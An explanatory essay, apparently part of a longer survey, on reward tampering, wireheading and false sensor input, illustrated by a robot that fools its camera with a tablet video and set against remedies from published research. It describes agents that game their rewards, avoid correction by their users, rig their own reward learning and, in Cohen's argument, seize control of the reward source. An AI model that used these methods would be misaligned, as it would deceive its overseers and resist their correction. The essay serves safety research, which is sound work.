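The same video file can appear in three of these rows. It is false input when it plays on a tablet in front of the lens, and it changes the reward function when it is in the folder of training examples. When it plays on a million screens, it is gaming if the AI's reward counts videos. Calling the failure "making fake videos" omits where the video enters the process, which is what a designer most needs to know.

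An agent can fail at its task even when its reward function is intact. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in simple grid worlds and rewarded them for relieving simulated needs, such as the need to explore or to pick something up. Some agents could also take an action that reset all their needs to zero. Metoyer classes this as input tampering because it changes the reward function's inputs, not the function itself. When the task was to find a key and open a door, agents learned to solve it in only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. This was a failure of learning, since solving the task would have earned more reward than only resetting the needs.

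Other writers define these categories differently. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort failures by what the agent exploits. They group reward tampering with tricks involving camera angles because both alter the medium through which people oversee the agent. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) separates reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with reward mechanisms, from wireheading, in which it modifies its own reward processing. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, treats the delusion box as a precise analogue of the original experiments on rats, at least for reinforcement-learning agents, so his use of "wireheading" also covers false input.

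The category matters mainly because it suggests how to fix the problem. Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better description of the task, whereas wireheading calls for a system whose agent can't gain control of its reward signal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly distinguishes flawed rewards, which designers should revise, from environments with too few constraints, which they should fix, but adds that the boundary is fuzzy. The tablet fits both categories, since the designers could either train the reward model to give screens a low score or keep screens out of the robot's reach.

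### A diagram of the incentive to tamper

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. A square represents a decision by the agent, a diamond represents a reward, and circles represent everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, while a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to more reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Even then, whether it has the incentive depends on the details.

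For one step of the robot's work, the diagram starts with a square for its action, $A_1$. An arrow leads to a circle for the room, $S_2$, because the robot can move plates, and another leads from the room to a diamond for the reward, $R_2$. The reward also depends on whichever reward function is in force at the time, so this gets a circle of its own, $\Theta^R_2$, with an arrow to the reward. If the robot can reach the computer, an arrow also runs from its action to that circle. There are now two routes to a higher reward:

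$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$$

The household benefits only when the robot changes the room.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world. The designers want an agent to push diamonds into a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Two tiles hold the numbers that determine the reward for a rock and for a diamond, and each number flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. A user on another tile resets both numbers to their correct values if the agent passes by. A standard reinforcement-learning agent that plans perfectly sets both numbers to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

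Their main remedy for this is to have the agent judge future plans by its current reward function, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the result with the function it has now, even if the plan would replace that function along the way. At step $k$, in a job that ends at step $m$, it stops maximising the sum on the left and maximises the sum on the right:

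$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_k)$$

The only difference is the subscript of $\Theta^R$. No action can influence the current function because it was already in place when the agent chose its action. In the diagram, the arrow from the future reward function to the reward disappears, which removes the direct path through tampering.

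An agent can still have an indirect reason to tamper. If it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect its current one. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as though it would always pursue its current reward. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. The result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward for a state doesn't depend on which reward function is in force when the agent reaches it.

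### Why the remedy doesn't remove the tablet

When the robot judges its plans by its current reward model, it predicts the footage each plan would produce and adds up the scores the model would give that footage. In the earlier example of a 100-step job, clearing tables earned 5.4 and the tablet earned 78.4 after a 20-step set-up. Suppose the robot could also spend 20 steps editing the reward model so that it returned 1 for any footage. The remaining 80 steps would then earn 80, so a robot that maximised the reward it received would choose the edit.

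Judging plans by the current reward model makes the edit worthless. If the robot makes the edit and then stands still, the plan scores 0 because the camera still shows dirty plates. If it makes the edit and then clears tables for the remaining 80 steps, the plan scores 4.32, less than it would have scored without the edit. This removes the robot's best way to cheat, but using the tablet is almost as good and still scores 78.4, because the current reward model already gives a high score to the footage on it.

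The diagram gives the same answer. When the reward depends on footage, the diagram needs circles for the observation, $O_2$, and for how the camera's view relates to the table, $\Theta^O_2$. The tablet's route is

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

and it never passes through the reward function. Fixing the reward function in place removes none of these arrows. A robot that paid its neighbour would be just as safe from the remedy, since its route runs through real events in the room.

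The remedy could make matters worse if an AI has adopted a reward for videos of happy people. A universe full of such videos scores extremely well by the AI's current reward function. If the AI also foresees that its designers would correct that function, it has the same reason to avoid them as the rock-collecting agent has to avoid the user.

Everitt and colleagues don't claim that this remedy deals with false input. For that, they propose computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the state. They leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

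There is some experimental evidence on the point. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging changes by current values into a working method. The learner first trains on experience that contains no cheating, which gives it an estimate of how good different behaviour is. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the learner then does the following:

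1. It predicts the policy it would have after some further training with the new experience, and the policy it would have without it.
2. It scores both policies using its current estimate.
3. It discards the experience if including it would lead to a lower score.

Opryshko and colleagues tested this on four grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks. The learners generally avoided the exploits and performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward.

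One of the grid worlds, Tomato Watering, contains something very like the tablet. The agent has to water tomatoes as they dry out, but a bucket in the garden distorts its perception so that every tile looks like a watered tomato. Opryshko and colleagues found that the method worked here only if they gave the learner a model of the garden that tracked the real tomatoes, and the learner used it to score its plans. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where he is standing. The table-clearing robot has no such model, because the frames it predicts would show the clip on the tablet.

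Opryshko and colleagues also warn that their method can let through an exploit that the learned reward already scores highly. For instance, if the learned reward in CoastRunners included the points for hitting targets, the method wouldn't stop the boat from circling to collect them. The same limitation applies to a reward model trained on videos of people clearing tables. It gives a convincing clip a high score from the start, so the robot can use the tablet without any change to its values.

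## What if the agent is still learning from what it records?

So far, the table-clearing robot has used a reward model that its designers finished training before they switched it on. Suppose they let the model keep learning. The robot saves footage as it works, the household labels each clip as a success or a failure, and every night the designers' software retrains the model on the larger collection. Households differ, so there is a good case for this. But a clip that the robot plays to its own camera can now affect later scores as well as earning one when it is played, because the clip joins the collection used to retrain the model.

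This can undo a safeguard. Suppose the designers of the earlier 100-step job have lowered the score for a screen to 0.05. Then 80 steps in front of the tablet earn 4.0, less than the 5.4 from clearing tables. If a few clips of the tablet then enter the collection with the label "success", and the score rises to 0.5, the same 80 steps earn 40. A robot that judged its plans by its current reward model would have no reason to add those clips, but like the rock-collecting agent, it might try to avoid being corrected.

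### Footage as evidence

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, seems to offer a solution. In this framework, a person and an AI act in the same world and try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is, so the AI has to infer it from what the person does.

The argument associated with Russell is that such an agent gains nothing by faking its observations. It isn't trying to receive good-looking footage, because footage is only evidence about a reward that stays the same whatever the camera receives. By Bayes' rule, a clip $o$ changes the agent's belief in a candidate reward $R$ as follows:

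$$P(R\mid o)=\frac{P(o\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(o)}$$

Footage of a person choosing to clear the table is informative because some candidate rewards make that choice more likely than others. If the robot made the clip itself and knows it, the clip would look the same whatever the person wanted. Then $P(o\mid R)$ is equal for every candidate, so it cancels and the robot's beliefs don't change. The robot has also used 20 steps to set up a tablet that blocks its view of the only person it could learn from.

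In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) report that some AI safety researchers accepted this argument. Others replied that the agent observes only the person's actions, which depend on the reward, and that a fault can corrupt these as easily as it can corrupt a reward signal.

The argument depends on the robot treating its own clips differently from everyone else's, and some learners don't. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learns to predict an expert stock trader who has private information, so in the training data every purchase comes before a profit. When the model trades, it lacks that information and buys or sells more or less at random. It still predicts a profit each time, because it treats its own purchase as evidence that the price was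 about to rise. More data of the same kind would not help, since the model already predicts the expert as well as anyone could without the private information.

### Everitt's two states

In Tom Everitt's 2017 counterexample, a more careful agent reasons correctly by Bayes' rule and still ends up preferring a state in which its observations are false. There are two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The agent can take action $a_1$ to reach $s_1$, $a_2$ to reach $s_2$, or $w$ to let the person choose between $a^H_1$, which is more likely to lead to $s_1$, and $a^H_2$.

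For the table-clearing robot, $s_1$ could be the kitchen with the tablet put away and $s_2$ the kitchen with the tablet playing in front of the camera. The person prefers $s_1$. Whenever the robot stands back in $s_2$, the person reaches out to remove the tablet, which is $a^H_1$. The robot sees only the clip, in which the person leaves everything as it is, and records $a^H_2$. Two hypotheses explain its records:

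| | State the person prefers | Person's real action in $s_2$ | Action the agent observes in $s_2$ | Chance of then moving to $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: observations in $s_2$ are false | $s_1$ | $a^H_1$ | $a^H_2$ | 50% |
| H2: observations in $s_2$ are true | $s_2$ | $a^H_2$ | $a^H_2$ | 50% |

Under H1 the person is trying to leave $s_2$ and succeeds half the time. Under H2 the person is trying to stay and fails half the time. Both hypotheses predict exactly the same records, so the ratio of their probabilities never moves:

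$$\frac{P(\mathrm{H1}\mid \text{records})}{P(\mathrm{H2}\mid \text{records})}=\frac{P(\mathrm{H1})}{P(\mathrm{H2})}$$

If the agent initially believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its observations in $s_2$ are false, it will still believe that after a thousand more observations there. Suppose the preferred state is worth 1 per step and the other nothing. The agent expects 0.9 per step in $s_2$ and 0.1 in $s_1$, so its best policy is to choose $a_2$ forever. But H1 is true, so the agent earns nothing. Spending time in $s_1$ can't correct the mistake, because the person's two actions have the same effect there and reveal no preference between the states.

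When Everitt first presented the example, one reader objected that it gives the agent an action the person lacks. The person can't move from $s_1$ to $s_2$, so can't show any reluctance to go there. If the agent had only the person's actions, its false belief about $s_2$ wouldn't matter. Everitt answered that the agent needn't be able to reach $s_2$ on purpose, because a chance event could take it there, as long as it could then keep itself there. In the robot's case, somebody might leave a television on in front of it.

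Another reader thought a programming mistake would make a better example than the misperceived action. The designers might connect the agent to a simple automated system that always picks the same action, and the agent would mistake it for the person. Or the person might not act on their real preferences. Everitt agreed that drugs or propaganda could be modelled in much the same way. He had chosen a sensory error because it doesn't require an irrational person, and he thought it plausible because people can construct images that neural networks misread. The robot's camera can be misled without specially constructed images, since the tablet does it by playing an ordinary video.

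The agent in the example acts sensibly on a false belief that its evidence can't correct, without intending to deceive itself. Russell's argument therefore survives in a narrower form. An agent gains nothing from a clip it knows is fake, but it may keep watching a fake it can't recognize. Everitt and colleagues concede that trapping this kind of agent takes a more elaborate construction than trapping an ordinary reinforcement learner, so this kind of agent may be less vulnerable.

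### How much evidence is enough?

Everitt and colleagues also prove a more general result about agents that receive a reward signal and treat it only as evidence of the true reward. Suppose that the signal is false in at most two states and the agent doesn't know which. With true rewards between 0 and 1, the agent can still lose, in the worst case, an average of

$$1-\frac{1}{n}$$

per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. If there are 100 such states, that is 0.99 of a possible 1. An agent that simply maximises the signal can do equally badly. Treating the signal as evidence doesn't help if the only evidence about a state comes from being in it, because a state that exaggerates its own value is then never contradicted.

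The agent can learn the true reward if it can assess each state from other states. If observations are false in at most $q$ states, it is enough to assess each state either from one state that is certainly safe or from more than $2q$ different states, because then most of the observations must be right. If only the spot behind the tablet is corrupt, three states are enough. Everitt and colleagues doubt that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning meets this condition in general, since a person's action reveals preferences only about states within a few steps of the current one. Everitt also pointed out that several corrupt states could give matching false observations, which would mislead an agent that checked each observation against only one other. The condition gives designers a reason to collect feedback separately from the agent's own actions.

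### Choosing which clips count

The agents in these examples take into account what caused their observations. The robot's nightly retraining is cruder because it moves the reward model towards whatever is in the folder. Armstrong and colleagues give exact conditions under which an agent can steer such a process.

Let $h_n$ be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process $\rho$ is then a rule that assigns a probability $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$ to each candidate reward. The agent doesn't know which environment $\mu$ it is in, and its starting beliefs about that are $\xi$. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some fixed rule $\eta$, linking environments to rewards, such that

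$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

The right reward is a fact about the environment, and the agent's history only helps it discover which environment it is in.

A weaker condition concerns averages. Write $e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$ for the mixture of rewards that the agent ends up with after a given history. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point $h_m$ in the history, the expected mixture

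$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. If it isn't, the process is *riggable*, and the agent can push its own goal in a chosen direction. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The same structure fits a robot that picks its own training clips. Suppose that Anna and Ben share the house, and that the robot will film one of them after dinner and adopt that person's habit as its reward. One habit is to stack the dishes in the sink, and a robot rewarded for this, by $R_{\text{sink}}$, can earn 10. The other is to wash them and put them away, which is harder, and a robot rewarded for it, by $R_{\text{wash}}$, can earn only 1. Whether the robot can steer the process depends on what it already believes about the household:

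| What the robot believes | Expected reward function if it films Anna | Expected reward function if it films Ben | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna stacks and Ben washes | $R_{\text{sink}}$ | $R_{\text{wash}}$ | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to do either, independently | Half of each | Half of each | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| Both have the same habit, equally likely to be either | Half of each | Half of each | Uninfluenceable |

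In the top row, the robot films Anna and gets the easy goal, since 10 is more than 1. The robot isn't learning here, because it already knew what the clip would show.

In the middle row, filming either person gives the same average, so the robot can't expect to push its goal in a particular direction. But suppose Anna stacks and Ben washes. The robot then becomes certain of $R_{\text{sink}}$ if it films Anna and of $R_{\text{wash}}$ if it films Ben. The household is the same in both cases, so no fixed rule from households to rewards could produce both results, and the robot's choice of clip has helped to determine its goal.

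A clip that the robot stages is like the top row. If the robot can hire the neighbour to stack dishes on camera, it knows what the footage will show, so the process is riggable even if the robot doesn't know what Anna and Ben do.

Riggable processes can produce stranger behaviour than picking an easy goal. Suppose that filming Anna loses the robot a point under either reward, perhaps because she eats upstairs. The robot still films her, because 9 is more than 1, although the trip is a waste under both rewards. An agent may also refuse to learn, as the robot would if it left the lens cap on during dinner. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent in the child's position knows that both its parents would recommend medicine. As long as it doesn't ask, its reward remains an even mixture of the two careers. It therefore avoids both parents, goes straight for the banker's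 money and credits itself with 4.9. By the reward its parents would have given it, it scores −0.1, whereas an agent that accepted their answer would have scored 0.9.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened under some fixed policy, regardless of what the agent does. They compare two instructions. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time has a reason to write the note itself. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on can still forge a note, but the forgery is no evidence of what that person would have written. For the robot, the corresponding goal comes from the clips that the household would have recorded without it.

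But no one ever collects those clips, so the robot has to estimate them, and its designers have to define "recorded" and "household" in terms it can apply. They must also settle these definitions before the robot starts work. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, but being able to correct the robot was a large part of the reason for letting it learn on the job.

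### Forbidding actions that shift the goal

Another option is to keep the learning rule unchanged and restrict what the agent may do. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that treats its reward $r$ as evidence about an unknown utility function $u$, which gives a value to each state of the world. The agent starts with a belief $C(u)$ about which utility function is true.

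Learning alone doesn't change the agent's incentives. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent which updates its beliefs about the reward function from the rewards it observes, and maximises expected utility under the updated beliefs, values each action exactly as a reward maximiser does. In their example, a chess-playing agent can hold a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It believes that losing is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The agent can create evidence for the less likely reward function by losing on purpose and rewiring its sensor to show a reward of 1. Only that function assigns 1 to losing, so the agent becomes certain of it and values the loss at 1, which is more than the neutral position's 0.

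Everitt and Hutter block this by comparing two predictions. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, taking account of anything it has done to its sensors. $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the true utility of $s$ is $r$, given its beliefs about $u$. The agent may take an action only if the two agree in every state that the action could lead to:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every } r$$

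It follows that

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(u)$$

so the agent can't expect a permitted action to shift its belief about the goal, though what it then observes may do so. Everitt and Hutter's analogy is a fridge. Deciding to open it shouldn't affect your belief that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door breaks the rule, because you know in advance what you will see.

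The chess agent can no longer rewire its sensor to report 1, because it would then be certain of observing a 1, while its beliefs about utility give a 1 a probability of only 1/3. It must now judge losing by its original beliefs, which make losing worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(1)=-\tfrac{1}{3}$, so it holds the neutral position. The designers only need to compare two of the agent's predictions, so they don't have to find a representation of "my sensor is broken" inside a neural network or list the ways an agent might tamper with a sensor.

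They do need those predictions to agree whenever the sensors are working. In Everitt and Hutter's toy experiment, with 10 possible utility functions and 7 possible rewards, they could derive suitable beliefs from two states they knew were free of interference. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose to corrupt its reward, while the restricted agent usually had only honest actions left. It's an open question how to find suitable beliefs for a kitchen robot, where a utility function would have to cover everything people might want done with their dishes. Everitt and Hutter expect their method could be adapted to agents that learn from human actions, but they haven't shown it.

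The constraint also doesn't rule out all false evidence. In the neutral position, the agent could fix its sensor at 0, the value it already expected to observe. It would have no reason to do this, and Everitt and Hutter think that sensors rarely get corrupted by accident.

A more serious limit is that their proof covers only an agent that acts once. A chess example from Armstrong and colleagues suggests what could go wrong when an agent acts more than once. A coin toss decides which side the agent will play, and the agent gets its reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance that its reward will favour white is still even, so its expected goal stays the same. But the agent will now be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. A constraint on the agent's average belief would not prevent this.

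### Does an advanced agent seize the source of its goal?

The agents above were given their beliefs about which observations to trust. Cohen and colleagues ask what happens when a capable agent has to work this out for itself. As described earlier, it may conclude that what satisfied its operators was the sending of the reward. Their argument applies to an agent with a learned goal, and it rests on six assumptions, which in outline are:

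1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its surroundings.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended and against the goal of receiving the signal.
4. An experiment to tell these goals apart costs little under either of them.
5. With a rich enough range of actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out.
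6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest that can be won.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to run a test like the one with the plastic strawberry. The table-clearing robot could play one clip to its camera and see whether the clip is labelled "success". A "success" label would favour the goal of producing footage. Under the fifth assumption, the robot has some way to take over the labelling, and under the sixth, the household will fail to stop it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

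Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the fifth assumption fails for an AI with a restricted set of actions, though internet access may be enough to restore it. The third assumption matters most for an agent that learns from recordings. Advocates of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning would reject it, because they want to build the agent to know from the start that the goal is what the person wants. It's uncertain whether designers can do this for a learned system, and Everitt's example suggests that it wouldn't always be enough.

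Another objection critics have raised in online discussions is that an agent may investigate where its reward comes from without wanting the reward, as a monk might study the causes of pleasure without seeking it. Cohen replied that an agent that refines its idea of success according to the reward it observes, and then pursues success, is deliberately optimising reward, whatever its deeper reason, and that it satisfies the first four assumptions. Cohen has also argued that a sufficiently advanced agent must test rival models of what leads to its reward, because it would otherwise fail at some tasks.

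This reply works for an agent that treats reward as the test of success, but the critics doubt that training must produce such an agent. Another critic accepted that advanced agents might intervene in the provision of reward but couldn't see how the six assumptions alone led to a catastrophe. That complaint is fair, because an agent might secure its supply of rewards without doing anyone much harm. The argument for human extinction must also assume that the agent would keep using resources to make the supply slightly safer, and that it would need resources people depend on.

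### When the designers make the clips

Artificial clips don't always corrupt a goal. Albaba, Li and colleagues, in *NIL*, a method presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, train simulated robots on demonstrations that no one ever performed. The name stands for "No-data Imitation Learning", and a video generator takes the place of the expert:

1. The researchers render one image of the robot in its starting position and write a short prompt that names the robot and the skill.
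2. A pretrained video model, which they don't train any further, generates a clip of the robot performing the skill.
3. A policy controls the robot's joints in a physics simulator, and the simulator renders video of the resulting movement.
4. The policy learns to make the rendered video resemble the generated clip.

The reward at each step is

$$R_t=\zeta S_{v,t}+\beta S_{M,t}+\eta P_t$$

Here $S_{v,t}$ is the similarity between the last eight frames of the two videos, computed with a pretrained network, and $S_{M,t}$ is the overlap between the robot's outlines in them. $P_t$ penalizes problems such as jerky movement and slipping feet. All three weights are 1.

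This imitation reward is for matching a fake video, but the policy has no way to make a substitution. It can't choose the clip, alter it or add another to the collection. It also can't put a screen in front of the camera, because it controls only the turning force at each joint. The simulator computes the picture from where the body really is, so the policy can change the picture only by moving the body.

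The method did well on a humanoid robot called the Unitree H1, scoring 396.1 for walking, where an expert scores 400. A leading imitation method that learned from 25 motion-capture recordings scored 393.5. On another humanoid, the Unitree G1, the motion-capture method did better, scoring 393.4 to the new method's 356.9. These scores measure speed and stability, and they depend less on the clip than one might expect. A policy trained on the penalties alone reached 363.6 on the H1, though it couldn't walk straight.

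The simulator enforces the laws of physics, but it doesn't check whether the clip shows what the designers wanted. When Albaba and colleagues used an older version of their video generator, the robot learned an unbalanced gait with asymmetric leg movements. It had faithfully imitated a poor example, and the researchers had to notice this and choose a better example.

An agent's own output can be useful training data if something outside the agent determines the results. Douglas and colleagues found that their predictive models stopped treating their own actions as evidence once they had trained on enough records of those actions and what followed. A model that buys at random and trains on the real losses that follow learns that its purchases don't predict the market. The table-clearing robot's nightly retraining lacks this protection, because the label on each new clip depends on footage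 that the robot can stage. Having the designers supply every reference clip, as in *NIL*, would not be enough to fix this. A physical robot would still be scored on video from a real camera, and it could satisfy the comparison by playing the designers' clip back to that camera.

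## Does training on human behaviour have to produce an agent that wants the video?

A robot that plays the designers' clip to its own camera can earn a high score, but training won't necessarily produce a robot that does this. The earlier arithmetic was for an agent that predicts its score and picks the plan with the highest total. Many trained agents never do that, because they act on a finished policy, without the score used to train it. Such an agent may pursue something other than what its training objective measured.

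### What the training objective pays for

Behavioural cloning penalises the tablet trick. If the person in recorded situation $s_i$ took action $a_i$, training lowers the average prediction error over all $N$ recorded moments:

$$L(\pi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Suppose the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.80 at every moment, and a change to the network would shift a tenth of that probability to fetching a tablet. The probability of the person's action would fall to 0.72, and the error would rise from 0.22 to 0.33. Nothing would offset the rise, because the formula has no term for what the robot's camera receives later.

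An imitation reward can encourage the same trick, because it depends on observations that the agent's own actions produce. Suppose a discriminator that receives only frames, as in Torabi and colleagues' version for raw video, scores the robot's clumsy table clearing at 0.8, where 1 means clearly the agent's. With $-\log D$ as the reward, the robot earns 0.22 per step, or about 22 over 100 steps. If the robot instead spends 20 steps setting up a tablet that plays the demonstrators' own footage, a discriminator that can't detect the tablet's edges can do no better than chance. At a score of 0.5, each of the remaining 80 steps earns 0.69, for a total of about 55. Ho and Ermon's original discriminator also receives the agent's actions, so it could learn that people clearing tables don't stand still holding a screen.

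*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research organisation FAR AI, also compares training methods in which a main system acts in the world and a helper, such as a reward model, trains or checks it. The post subjectively rates the main system's ability to exploit flaws in the helper as medium under both reinforcement learning on a learned reward and imitation learning. It rates the incentive to do so as high under reinforcement learning and low under imitation learning. An imitator's nearest equivalent to exploiting a reward is fitting its dataset too closely, which the post treats as fairly harmless.

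A reader of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggested that an imitator could still cheat if it could act in the world during training. It could accept worse imitation for a while, install surveillance or make people more predictable, and then imitate them more accurately. Another participant replied that this would never work under cloning on a fixed dataset. People don't normally install cameras, so doing it raises the error, and changing people's behaviour can't alter existing recordings. The strategy would work under reinforcement learning if the agent was rewarded for choosing whatever a human labeller chooses in the same situation. An agent would be unlikely to find it by trial and error, but the participant thought an agent that understood its own situation quite probably could.

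The same participant conceded that a cloned agent might have learned the goal of doing whatever people are doing when it acts. The dataset can't rule this out, because it only shows how people behaved before the robot existed. A robot with this goal would have a reason to keep the household to a rigid routine, since predictable people are easier to copy. If it judged what people were doing from its camera alone, a clip of somebody sitting still would be even easier to copy. Cloning doesn't reward either strategy, so the goal would have to come from the way the network happened to generalise.

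### Is an imitator safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue against the claim that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction. They point out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very poorly, whereas training pushes an advanced imitator to imitate them well. The same reasoning applies to the tablet, since people clearing tables don't hold up clips of themselves doing it.

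They then rebut six counterarguments, most of which involve part of the imitator pursuing its own aim. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, resembles the surveillance example. In this argument, predicting people well requires decisions about what to pay attention to, and a process inside the network makes those decisions to predict accurately. The process would seek control over humanity, since that would help with almost any aim.

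Cohen and Hutter answer that this process has only observed its choices affecting one computation, which ends with the prediction. A model of the world in which its choices affect nothing else explains all its observations. Adding effects on the outside world would make the model more complex, and the process has no evidence for them. If it favours simple explanations, it will never consider acting on the outside world.

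Another of the six arguments is that "do the task as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "do it as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit the whole dataset. A theory in which people behave like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few would be awkward.

A third argument concerns a hidden planner that imitates well during training and pursues its own ends afterwards. Cohen and Hutter have two replies:

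- Nothing that the planner observes tells it that it will still exist after the next update to the network, so it has no particular reason to plan that far ahead.
- During training, its only useful job is to approve the output of whichever part works out what a person would do. A fixed connection could do that job equally well, so training would tend to replace the planner with one.

They don't present the second reply as conclusive.

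*Just Imitate Humans?* considers a worry that matters more for the robot, which is that an imitator might learn how people plan before it learns what they want, and then plan like a person towards some inhuman goal. *Just Imitate Humans?* answers that human-like planning for roughly human-like goals looks nothing like taking over the world. That is reasonable about catastrophe but gives little reassurance about the tablet, because a person of ordinary competence who wanted footage of a cleared table could prop up a screen.

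In an online discussion of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, one commenter objected that nobody knows what a person would do with the power to dominate everyone else, since no one has had it. Some people would surely use it. He still expected imitation to be safe, but only because it probably wouldn't produce an AI that powerful, and he thought weakness was a poor guarantee of safety in the long run. Missing data is less of a problem in the tablet case, because plenty of people in the recordings could have faked the job and didn't. If a few contributors did mime it at a bare table, a clone would learn to do the same about as often as they did.

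### When the imitator has to improve

Pure imitation limits how good the robot can become. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a purely imitative model to exceed the people it imitates. A critic in another online discussion thought the limit was tighter, because people keep learning for months and years while a trained imitator stays as it is. Designers could add a system that learns on the job, but the agent would then no longer be a pure imitator, and the argument for its safety would no longer apply. The critic's example was an agent that learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind if it is trained further on the game's score. The critic's opponent thought that better algorithms could imitate how people learn as well as what they do, which would preserve the safety argument, but nobody has built such a system.

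A robot that starts as a clone and then improves by reinforcement learning, like the simulated ones that Lee and colleagues trained, is in the same position as the Pac-Man agent. A common precaution is to penalise departures from the clone, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the old. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this doesn't reliably control an advanced agent when the original policy is a predictive model of a trusted policy.

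Suppose that, in the earlier 100-step job, the clone would pick up the tablet once in 1,000 tries, and would then set it up and leave it playing. A new policy that always picks it up incurs a one-time penalty of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. If each unit of penalty cancels one unit of reward, the tablet is still worth 71.5, against 5.4 for clearing tables. The clone might well leave the tablet playing because it has no recordings of a person in that position, and so has little basis for predicting that the person would take it down.

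### Does reward become the goal?

Even when the objective rewards clips, the trained agent may not want them. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that want reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

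Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. At each press, the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot works out that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but this would mainly train it to press the button more, and nothing in its history has given it a reason to want that. If it has come to care about tidy rooms, it has a reason to refuse, because pressing the button all day would leave the rubbish on the floor. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, adds that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone changing its values, which is also why the rock-collecting agent avoids its user.

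Training selects for policies with high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets its reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people care about that above all else. Mathematical proofs that a learning method will find the policy with the highest reward don't settle the question for real learners, because real learners don't try everything. Under the proofs' assumptions, a learner would be certain to discover and take any sufficiently rewarding drug, however far away.

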